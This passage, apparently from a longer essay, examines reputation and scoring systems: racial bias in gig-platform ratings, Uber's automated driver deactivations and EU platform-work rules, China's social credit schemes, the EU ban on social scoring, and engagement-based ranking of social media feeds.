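The platform's pay rules magnified the effect of a 0.07-star gap in ratings. Franklin explains that a difference of a tenth of a star or less can move a worker into a lower pay bracket. Suppose workers with an average of at least 4.75 keep 50% of the price of a job and everyone else keeps 45%. A worker on 4.79 then earns $50 from a $100 job, while a worker on 4.72 earns $45, which is 10% less pay for a rating about 1.5% lower. The researchers estimated that non-White workers on the real platform earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned.

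After the change, the gap in top ratings almost disappeared. Rotman Insights Hub reports no racial difference in earnings for the same job among workers who joined after the switch. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* also limits this finding to new workers at one point, but elsewhere says the pay gap disappeared altogether. Workers who joined earlier presumably still had old star ratings on their records.

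The researchers looked at the gap between White and non-White workers, so a busy season or a run of difficult jobs at the same time as the switch would explain the result only if it affected the two groups differently. The platform did not announce the switch, so customers and workers could not prepare for it. The mix of workers or customers may still have changed, since this was one platform and it switched all its customers at once, not a random half.

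### Why two choices reduced the bias

According to the researchers, a mildly prejudiced customer can take off one star and still consider the rating good. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* describes how a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale removes this option, because the same customer would have to call good work bad to mark the worker down. Reputation inflation makes the lost star more harmful, since a four-star rating hurts a worker whose competitors nearly all get five.

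Customers who gave four stars instead of five explain only part of the gap, so others must have given fewer than four. If the extra 3.5 ratings in every hundred that fell short of five had all been fours, the average would have dropped by only 0.035 stars, half the actual difference. But the nearly equal shares of thumbs up suggest that non-White workers did not do many more bad jobs, since more customers should then have refused to use them again.

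To test the explanation, the researchers ran preregistered online experiments in which participants rated workers who performed equally well but differed in race. Their summary, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, reports the results for participants with "modern racist beliefs", meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. These participants were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on a five-star scale. Their beliefs affected their ratings less when they chose between thumbs up and thumbs down.

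In another version, participants kept the five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger racist beliefs then rated non-White workers more favourably than similar participants who had five stars and no instruction. DeCelles calls this the most interesting discovery in the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. The platform had changed both the number of choices and the question, whereas this version changed only the question. The result suggests that what customers ask themselves matters, and that a platform might reduce bias while keeping its stars.

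Participants in an online experiment may guess its purpose and hide their prejudice, and their ratings have no consequences. The platform's customers had no such reason to hide prejudice, but the ratings alone could not show what they were thinking. The two kinds of evidence therefore support each other, although the same team produced both.

### What a coarser scale loses

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating carries less information than a five-star scale. The researchers respond that there was little information to lose, since about 85% of ratings were already five stars. This is a fair point about the average rating, but it is less convincing for the lowest-rated workers, among whom an operator decides whom to remove. Customers may give three stars and one star for very different failures, and a thumbs down does not distinguish between them.

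Because most ratings are thumbs up, it also takes many ratings to tell workers apart. Suppose one worker satisfies 98% of customers and another satisfies 94%. After 50 ratings each, there is about a 22% chance that the second worker's record looks at least as good as the first's. An operator that acted quickly on small differences would often punish the wrong person.

The coarser thumbs-up-or-down scale also changes how much an angry customer affects a worker's score. On a five-star scale, a one-star rating lowers an otherwise perfect average as much as four four-star ratings. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the customer is furious or slightly disappointed, which limits the harm a malicious customer can do but makes small faults lower the score more.

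The researchers suggest that platforms ask several yes-or-no questions when they need more detail. A plumber's customer could say whether the plumber arrived on time, stopped the leak and left the room clean. DeCelles also suggests collecting detailed comments that don't affect pay and regularly checking the ratings for bias.

It is uncertain how well the result would carry over to other platforms. The study covered only male workers, and the researchers call for replication and for research on women and other groups. Customers can also judge a pipe repair more easily than the pleasantness of a taxi ride. Asking passengers whether they would ride with a driver again might invite prejudice that asking whether the driver drove safely would avoid. Where low ratings can lead to deactivation but don't affect pay, researchers would have to look for the gap in deactivations. I expect the thumbs-up/thumbs-down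 scale to help most against mild bias, because a customer who wants to punish non-White workers can do so with either scale.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

A fairer rating scale does not help a driver whom software has removed by mistake. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over driver deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The French authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions.

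The fine is based on the same EU restriction on automated decisions as the Schufa rulings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that Uber could rate and deactivate drivers but could not leave the decision entirely to software. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

Uber has appealed. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago and that drivers now have human reviews and a right to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated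 suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine, but it does not measure how much the threat of removal affected other drivers. If drivers do all they can to keep their ratings up, an operator needs to remove very few of them. The figure could also mean that drivers overestimate the risk of removal. If so, Uber could easily tell them the real risk, which might make them more willing to refuse an unsafe ride.

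Human review helps only if the reviewer can overrule the software's decision. In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers need real power to do this and must use it when there is good reason. An employee who approves every deactivation on a list does not meet this standard. The European Commission has proposed loosening the general rule on automated decisions, which would make the separate rules for platform workers more important.

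### The Platform Work Directive

Those rules are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. Each member state has to write the directive's requirements into its own law by 2 December 2026.

Platforms must tell workers in writing, in clear and plain language, about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. According to the National Law Review, they must do this by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Simet and Bacciarelli write that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also obtain an explanation of significant decisions, have a human review them and contest the result, according to a summary by the European Parliament and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

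The law also presumes that a person is an employee if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat one in five platform workers as self-employed, which deprives them of the minimum wage and other protections. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to communicate and organise.

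Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and some, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already complied with parts of the directive. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

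Supporters of the directive mostly complain about this delay. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to take late governments to court, where they can face fines. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) notes that no government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, and objects that any government can now undo the shared decision by doing nothing. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that unions also fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

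Platform companies have objected to the presumption of employment, arguing that many workers prefer to be independent and choose their own hours. That may be true, but it does not justify unexplained ratings or automatic dismissal. The rules on automated decisions also protect self-employed workers.

Critics also say the directive does too little about platforms that use subcontractors. A delivery rider may already be an employee, but of a small firm that does not control the app. In *Employees without Employers*, the labour-law scholars Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, to make food delivery platforms employ their riders directly. The company that sets the rules would then also be the employer responsible for their effects.

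### Evidence from workers' own data

The case against Uber began when French drivers, helped by the Swiss group PersonalData.io, requested the data the company held on them, including data about decisions that affected their work. In 2020, more than 170 drivers complained to the French authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The authority passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

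Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that Uber made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to request access to their data and did not say clearly how long it kept it. The decision on deactivations came six years after the complaint, too late to help drivers who needed income immediately. Fines also go to the state, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

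Workers can learn more by pooling their records. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers in the United Kingdom. They compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting, Uber kept a larger share of fares, jobs and pay became less predictable, and the differences between drivers grew.

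Waiting time is easy to miss in a record of individual trips. Suppose a driver earns £10 for each 20-minute trip and waits 10 minutes between trips, which comes to £20 an hour. If the wait doubles to 20 minutes, the driver earns only £15 an hour, even though the pay per trip is the same. Drivers' pooled records can show whether this is happening to many of them or only to one who works in a quiet area.

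The drivers in the audit were not a random sample, and a rise in the number of drivers or a fall in demand could also have lengthened the waits. Trip records also show only the jobs a driver did, not which other drivers were nearby or why the software chose one of them instead. To find out whether a driver missed a job because of a low rating, an auditor would need the operator's record of every driver it considered for that job.

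## Social credit in China

In China, airlines and railways may refuse to sell tickets to people who ignore a court order to pay a debt, because the Supreme People's Court puts these defaulters on a public blacklist. Uber, by contrast, can remove a driver from its app but cannot stop the driver from boarding a train. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* reports that by the end of 2018 the blacklist had stopped people from buying 17 million plane tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets.

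China has no single score that an algorithm gives to each of its 1.4 billion people, though foreign accounts have often described one. According to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, an analysis by the German research institute MERICS, an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan.

### Lists, files and a few local scores

Different Chinese authorities run many schemes under the name "social credit". Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, called the system an "ecosystem of initiatives" and found it a fairly crude tool. At the national level, courts and regulators keep blacklists of serious offenders and red lists of people and firms with good records. They also share files on whether companies obey the law. Some cities also give residents points. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu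 and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 such cities out of about 330.

Commercial scores add to the confusion. Sesame Credit (Zhima Credit) is an optional service in the payment app Alipay. In MERICS's interview *The social credit system*, Creemers describes it as partly a loyalty scheme, in which people with low scores merely miss out on rewards. But it is not entirely separate from the state, because it has incorporated the court's blacklist.

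Cristianini and Scantamburlo do not consider the Chinese system an autonomous social machine. In the national system, people are either put on a list or not, rather than given a score, and no algorithm hands out rewards and punishments automatically. Officials and judges make the decisions, so the system is closer to Cristianini and Scantamburlo's example of a post office than to a video recommender.

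China's social credit system is the most ambitious attempt so far to govern a country by reputation. In its 2014 plan, the government wrote of "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step". *Rule of Trust* (2018) identifies four mechanisms: authorities gather information, share it, label people and then punish them jointly. Because punishment is joint, someone who fails to pay one creditor can lose access to flights, luxury hotels, expensive private schools and senior jobs in state-owned companies. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, criticise the system for evaluating people out of context.

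Joint punishment also makes mistakes more harmful. Mistreanu (2018), in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, describes Liu Hu, a journalist who lost a defamation suit and accidentally paid his fine into the wrong account. He discovered he was on the blacklist when he tried to book a flight. He paid again, sent the judge proof and later pleaded with the judge in person, but his name stayed on the list.

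### Suining: 1,000 points and four classes

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began scoring its residents in January 2010. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) links the scheme to the local economy. In 2007, Suining had the lowest GDP per person of Jiangsu's 52 county-level areas. Its leaders partly blamed the residents, whom an official book called "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". The leaders hoped better behaviour would attract investment. They consulted the public first, collecting 5,000 questionnaires and revising the plan 19 times.

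Everyone started with 1,000 points. These were some of the deductions:

| Behaviour | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Having a child without permission, or counterfeiting | 35 |
| Failing to repay a loan | 30 to 50 |
| Theft or a traffic violation | 50 |
| Spreading false information or libel | 100 |

Residents with more than 970 points were in class A, and those with fewer than 600 were in class D. One traffic violation was enough to lose class A status, but it took nine to fall to class D. Class A residents were to get preferential access to jobs, while those in lower classes faced more scrutiny when they applied for loans, Party membership or even basic welfare. Lost points came back after two to five years.

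The stated aim was to make people more trustworthy, but the points also served the county's other goals. Global Voices (2010) reports that bringing in investment was among the acts that earned the most points, although an investor is not necessarily more honest than anyone else. The penalty for spreading a false rumour was twice the penalty for theft. One blogger pointed out that the scheme also punished spitting and selling goods in forbidden areas, which are often associated with poverty. The well-known writer Yi Zhongtian supported the experiment as a response to moral decline, but most online opinion was critical.

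In March 2010, the county published residents' names, addresses and scores on the front page of a local newspaper. Officials gave interviews to the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, which then published a scathing report. Other critics, including a state-run newspaper, compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan had issued in occupied China. The county defended itself in a 10,000-word article, which it removed several days later.

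The county then dropped the four classes. Mistreanu writes that it cancelled the whole pilot, but Knight found that it only reformed the system. It removed some deductions and refused to tell the press which ones. Knight's account is more detailed and draws on Chinese reports from the time, so it is probably more reliable.

### Rongcheng: a more popular version

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, introduced its system in late 2013. It also gave every adult 1,000 points and a grade, but became an official model. Zhang Lili, a researcher who was helping design the national system, told Mistreanu that residents accepted it because it basically deducted points only for breaking the law. The top grade brought small benefits, such as a 300-yuan (about $45) discount on heating. People with a D grade could not get government jobs or subsidies.

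About 90% of residents had an A when Mistreanu visited. Since everyone started with 1,000 points, an A may have meant little more than that officials had recorded nothing bad. It was therefore about as informative as a five-star rating where nearly everyone has one.

Some residents told Mistreanu that behaviour had improved. One driver said that people began stopping at pedestrian crossings because they feared losing points, but that it had since become a habit. If so, reactivity had a good effect here. However, Mistreanu had no accident figures or similar city for comparison, and people may not speak freely to a foreign journalist about a government scheme.

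A year later, the South China Morning Post found that few people in the city centre had heard of their score. Public employees knew about it because permanent jobs in public institutions required at least an A. In a nearby village, Yang Qiuyun recorded good deeds with pen and paper and added up the points on an old calculator. She said nobody had lost any points in the first year. Like the employers who gave lenient ratings in the online labour market, she would have faced consequences for giving a bad mark, in her case among her neighbours.

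The village's points favoured people with money. One man got 2 points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop, and another got 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. At the first man's rate, a villager without money to spare would have to work 120 hours to earn as many points as the donor.

Rongcheng's rules became more political in July 2018, when the city began deducting points from petitioners who did not follow its procedures. Petitioning means appealing to higher authorities after local ones have failed to help, and it can embarrass local officials. A man named Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute. The city took 10 points from him for each of 95 complaints he made in the three weeks after the rules took effect, and the loss of 950 points lowered his rating to a D. The complaints may have been a nuisance, but they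 were not evidence of dishonesty.

### How far the rules went beyond the law

Liu and Rona-Tas studied a similar system in a city they call "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rules, 124 for rewards and 265 for penalties, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. About two-thirds of the offences were already subject to legal sanctions, so the other third extended the authorities' power beyond existing law. Two-thirds of the political offences concerned petitioning, which is legal.

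Adding up points also makes very different acts interchangeable. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteering could cancel out abusing a family member. A court might show some leniency towards a volunteer, but it would not treat the abuse as if it had never happened.

The system also treated groups differently. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties but had 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These figures are counts of rules and do not measure how often officials applied them. Government employees had more ways to earn points than ordinary citizens, but the rules also regulated their behaviour more closely, for example by penalising them for playing cards at work.

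### Public support and private doubts

Genia Kostka's *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019) reports an online survey of 2,209 people in China, in which 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most. Many saw the systems as a way to get benefits and encourage honest dealing. But most respondents knew social credit from commercial services like Sesame Credit, and only 7% said they belonged to a local government system, so the survey is weak evidence that people liked schemes such as Rongcheng's.

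Support for social credit also depends on what people know about it. In an experiment with Chinese students, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that telling them how the government could use social credit for repression reduced their support. Telling them that it helped maintain social order did not increase their support. Some of the approval in surveys may therefore come from people who have heard only about the benefits.

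*Metricocracy* (Liu, 2025), a talk based on fieldwork inside the social credit bureaucracy, describes widespread data fabrication. Local officials and citizens kept up the appearance of a working system while privately admitting that it was futile. Liu argues that the system survives because it advances officials' careers. If so, its objective in these places is closer to producing good reports for superiors than to building trust among residents, since officials would keep it going even if trust did not improve.

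The central government scores cities on their social credit work, which gives officials a reason to produce such reports. The 2026 indicators, set out in the Huanan government's *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工*, award a city one point for each of five central policy documents it reposts on its website. Reposting a document is easy to measure but is a very poor proxy for carrying out the policy.

### National limits and the right to repair a record

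MERICS found that by 2022, cities had ended their points schemes or made them voluntary where they went beyond the law. The central government has also restricted what local officials may record and how they may punish people. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, and the central bank publish a catalogue of permitted information. The NDRC's explanatory note, *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明*, lists 13 categories, including court judgments, professional qualifications and whether people keep to contracts. Public bodies may not add anything else to credit records unless a law, a national or local regulation, or a central policy document allows it.

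A second list does the same for penalties. NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明* names 14 measures, including severe ones such as restrictions on leaving the country and on schooling. New editions replaced both lists in April 2026 and are valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

These limits make it harder for a county to invent its own offences, as Suining did. But the exception for central policy documents is large, because the Communist Party's leadership and the government can issue them without passing a law. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum made a more basic objection in a blog post that the South China Morning Post quotes. If a law unjustly restricts speech or religion, he argued, a blacklist that enforces it adds to the injustice.

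China still had no national social credit law in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, although the government had published a draft in November 2022. Cities continue to pass their own rules. Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a city regulation that the province approved in July, defines social credit as meeting one's legal duties and keeping one's agreements. This is much narrower than Suining's interest in residents' morals. The Chaoyang regulation also has a chapter on the rights of those the system records.

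People and companies can apply to have bad records removed, which Chinese officials call "credit repair". CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* reports that new rules on this took effect on 1 April 2026. The rules, published by the NDRC, forbid authorities to charge applicants and require them to process applications online. Private credit companies that copy records from the government's website must keep their copies up to date, or the authorities may stop sharing data with them. Without this requirement, a person could clear an official record and still lose a contract because of an old copy. Anyone who submits false documents gets a new bad record for three years and cannot repair the original one during that time.

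China still uses blacklists. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports on a new list from the financial regulator, under rules that take effect in October. But the court list of defaulters shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to Beijing Review. More people may be paying their debts, or courts may be removing names more readily.

### The cost of opting out

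Sesame Credit is voluntary, unlike Rongcheng's system, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo doubt that joining stays a free choice as a system grows. They call the problem "gravitational pull". Once most people have a score, anyone without one may look suspicious and lose opportunities. Each person then has a reason to join even if everyone would prefer a world without scores.

Suppose five tenants would cause a landlord average losses of €100, €200, €300, €400 and €500 a year, and each has a score that shows this accurately. If nobody shows their score, the landlord charges each of them the average, €300. The two safest tenants can save money by showing theirs. The average for the other three is then €400, so the landlord raises their charge, and the €300 tenant has a reason to show a score too. The charge for the last two rises to €450, so the €400 tenant also shows a score, leaving only the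 riskiest tenant. If the safest tenant had refused on principle to show a score, the landlord might well have treated them like the riskiest one.

The landlord never forced anyone to reveal a score, but the €300 and €400 tenants did so only because others had gone first. Strong feelings about privacy can stop this process. If each tenant would pay €120 to keep their score private, only the two safest would reveal theirs. The other three would pay €400 each, so the €300 tenant would pay €100 more than their own risk justified. Better privacy settings would not solve this, because withholding a score still reveals something about the tenant. A rule against asking for the score, or against using it for certain decisions, would work better.

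### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Union has adopted a rule of the second kind. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain forms of social scoring since 2 February 2025, and makes no exception for people who agree to them. The ban covers private companies as well as public bodies. It applies if an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to harmful treatment that meets at least one of two conditions:

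- It happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- It is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

The European Commission published guidelines on the EU's ban on social scoring in February 2025. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it. It also forbids an insurer from using an AI system to set life insurance prices based on unrelated information about customers' bank spending. Ordinary credit scoring is allowed if it uses relevant financial data and follows consumer protection law. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say.

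The table applies these conditions to some familiar scores. The answers are predictions about how a court might decide, except for the examples in the guidelines.

| Score and use | Banned? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit score used for a loan | Probably not | Financial data inform a financial decision |
| AI credit score used to reject a job applicant | Possibly | The job may have nothing to do with repaying debts |
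| Average of passengers' star ratings | Probably not | Calculating an average does not require AI |
| AI that combines ratings and location data to deactivate drivers | Possibly | The context is the same, but the penalty may be disproportionate |
| Car insurance priced by an AI analysis of driving | Probably not | Dangerous driving is relevant, if the increase is proportionate |
| Rongcheng's points | Probably not | Officials apply fixed rules that people wrote |

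The last row follows from the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. Yang Qiuyun's calculator certainly falls outside the ban, and the Chinese court's blacklist probably does too, even though Chinese social credit is the usual example of what the ban is for. A European city that copied either would still have to comply with data protection law and respect fundamental rights.

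It is also unclear whether the definition of AI covers all credit scores. Schufa's new score is a sum of points that a customer can check by hand, although a company may use statistical methods to choose such points. If courts decide that simple formulas are not AI, a company could avoid the ban by using one, even if it refused people jobs because of unrelated debts. It would make more sense to judge a score by its consequences than by the complexity of its software.

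Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies that break the ban up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Uber fine and the Schufa rulings rest on data protection law, which applies to a much wider range of scores and is likely to remain more useful than the ban for most people with an unfair score.

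## Ranking posts on social media by engagement

Social media companies score posts as well as people, and a post with a low score may reach almost nobody without being banned. Users post far more than anyone could read, so software chooses what each person sees. The companies want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine which post to show next. Companies therefore use a proxy, engagement, which includes reactions such as likes, replies and shares.

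### Sixty predictions and one total

X, formerly Twitter, published the weights its main feed uses to rank posts on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, explains how the ranking works. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the user is to like, reply to or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. It then adjusts the totals, for example by cutting the totals for strangers' posts by a quarter, and shows about 35 of the highest-ranked posts.

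A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. The table shows how three posts would score for one user if only likes and replies counted.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Total if a reply weighs 5 | Total if a reply weighs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Local news report | 16% | 3% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
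| Insult aimed at a political party | 4% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.08 |

For the same user and the same posts, a reply weight of 5 ranks the insult first and the photo last, and a weight of 1 reverses the order.

The weights multiply one user's predicted reactions, not the number of reactions a post has received, so some people were wrong to conclude from the large negative weight that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to matter. If the user in the example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the insult, the insult's total would fall by 0.234 to about 0.09, which would put it last even with a reply weight of 5.

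The operator chooses these weights and can change them at any time. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, examined the first weights Twitter published, in 2023, when a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. A reply later counted as much as 27 likes, and in August 2026 it counted as much as 10.

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was glad that Twitter did not seem to count how long people paused on a tweet. He thought that counting pauses would promote trashy posts that people cannot help staring at. X's 2026 formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a user is predicted to spend on it. Under this formula, a predicted 25 seconds adds the same amount as a 20% chance of a like.

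Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of the 2023 release, but they do not show which posts the feed will favour. That depends on predictions learned from users' private data and on how users and the software respond to each other over time, so researchers have to study real feeds to find out.

### What posters learn

Users can adapt their posts to a ranking formula they have never seen, because they can tell which of their posts spread. Publishing the code makes this easier. After X released code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised posters to ask questions without giving the answer, leave hooks for replies and be "slightly contrarian". *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) gave musicians similar guidance on video, links and "reply loops".

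A good question can attract replies and start a good conversation, but insults and deliberate mistakes also attract replies. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. A politician who tries different kinds of post and repeats whatever spreads may therefore attack opponents more often without planning to.

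### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted time on Facebook to be good for people and expected them to spend less time there. Facebook therefore fairly clearly intended the change to do more than increase engagement.

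Facebook's formula used points to estimate how meaningful an interaction was. The Wall Street Journal described it in 2021, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. A like earned one point, a share without added text five, and a substantial comment 30, with extra credit when the people involved were close. But people also write long comments when they are furious with each other, so a hostile argument could earn a high score.

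Facebook's researchers concluded that the change was rewarding outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting to it. Parties in several European countries told the company that they now posted more attacks. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Staff proposed weakening the boost for posts likely to be shared widely. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if it would noticeably reduce interactions. If so, Facebook was by then closer to Korinek and Balwit's second story about Mark, in which he knows what his recommender is doing.

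Facebook disputed this account and said that political division had many older causes. The parties also had a reason to blame the platform for their own negative campaigns. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

### Auditing Twitter's feed

A user's feed may be angry because of the ranking or because the user chose to follow angry people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by comparing two timelines for each user. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants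 then answered questions about the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers about the chronological tweets typically varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
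| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (last two rows). Yet in Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

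Participants might have misjudged how angry an author was, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets, and found the same pattern. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The audit also covered only one point in time. If posters had already learned to write for the ranking, the chronological tweets were probably angrier than they would otherwise have been, which would mean the comparison understates the total effect.

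Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what users said they wanted. From roughly 20 tweets per person, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but it was calmer mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before.

Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. A platform would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, perhaps including more civil posts by opponents. But asking users what they want does not by itself give them a fairer picture of people they disagree with.

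Replies may help explain why a feed can promote values its users don't share. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Users tended to share the values of the accounts they followed, with a correlation of 0.30, but the correlation between their values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

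People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to object, and the software then predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more. They have not tested this experimentally, and the evidence on replies is thin. They recorded 961 reactions, and only about 65 of these were replies if the 6.8% share they report applies here. Even so, a formula that gives replies ten times the weight of likes could easily show people more of the posts they object to.

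### Changing what people see

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered people's X feeds, without X's help, to test whether a feed changes attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a preprint of an article that appeared in *Science* in 2025, describes the experiment. In the summer before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,256 people used a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts containing at least four of them.

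After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. These attitudes move slowly, so three years of change is a small shift. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasted. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small.

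The change had no statistically significant effect on engagement, which might encourage operators to adopt it. But the experiment was too small to rule out a drop that a company might well object to. The group with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in its control group, which is 16% lower.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X's ranking without modifying it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on separately from the effects of turning it off.

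Turning the ranking on made users' views more conservative on several current issues. For example, 25.2% of the users who were switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched users were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalty and their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

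The ranked feed contained a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% compared with 14.6%) and a much smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3% compared with 26.7%). People who turned it on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still have seen after turning it off. For example, if someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the ranking leads them to follow five activists who each post ten times a day, a third of their chronological feed will come from the activists when they return to it.

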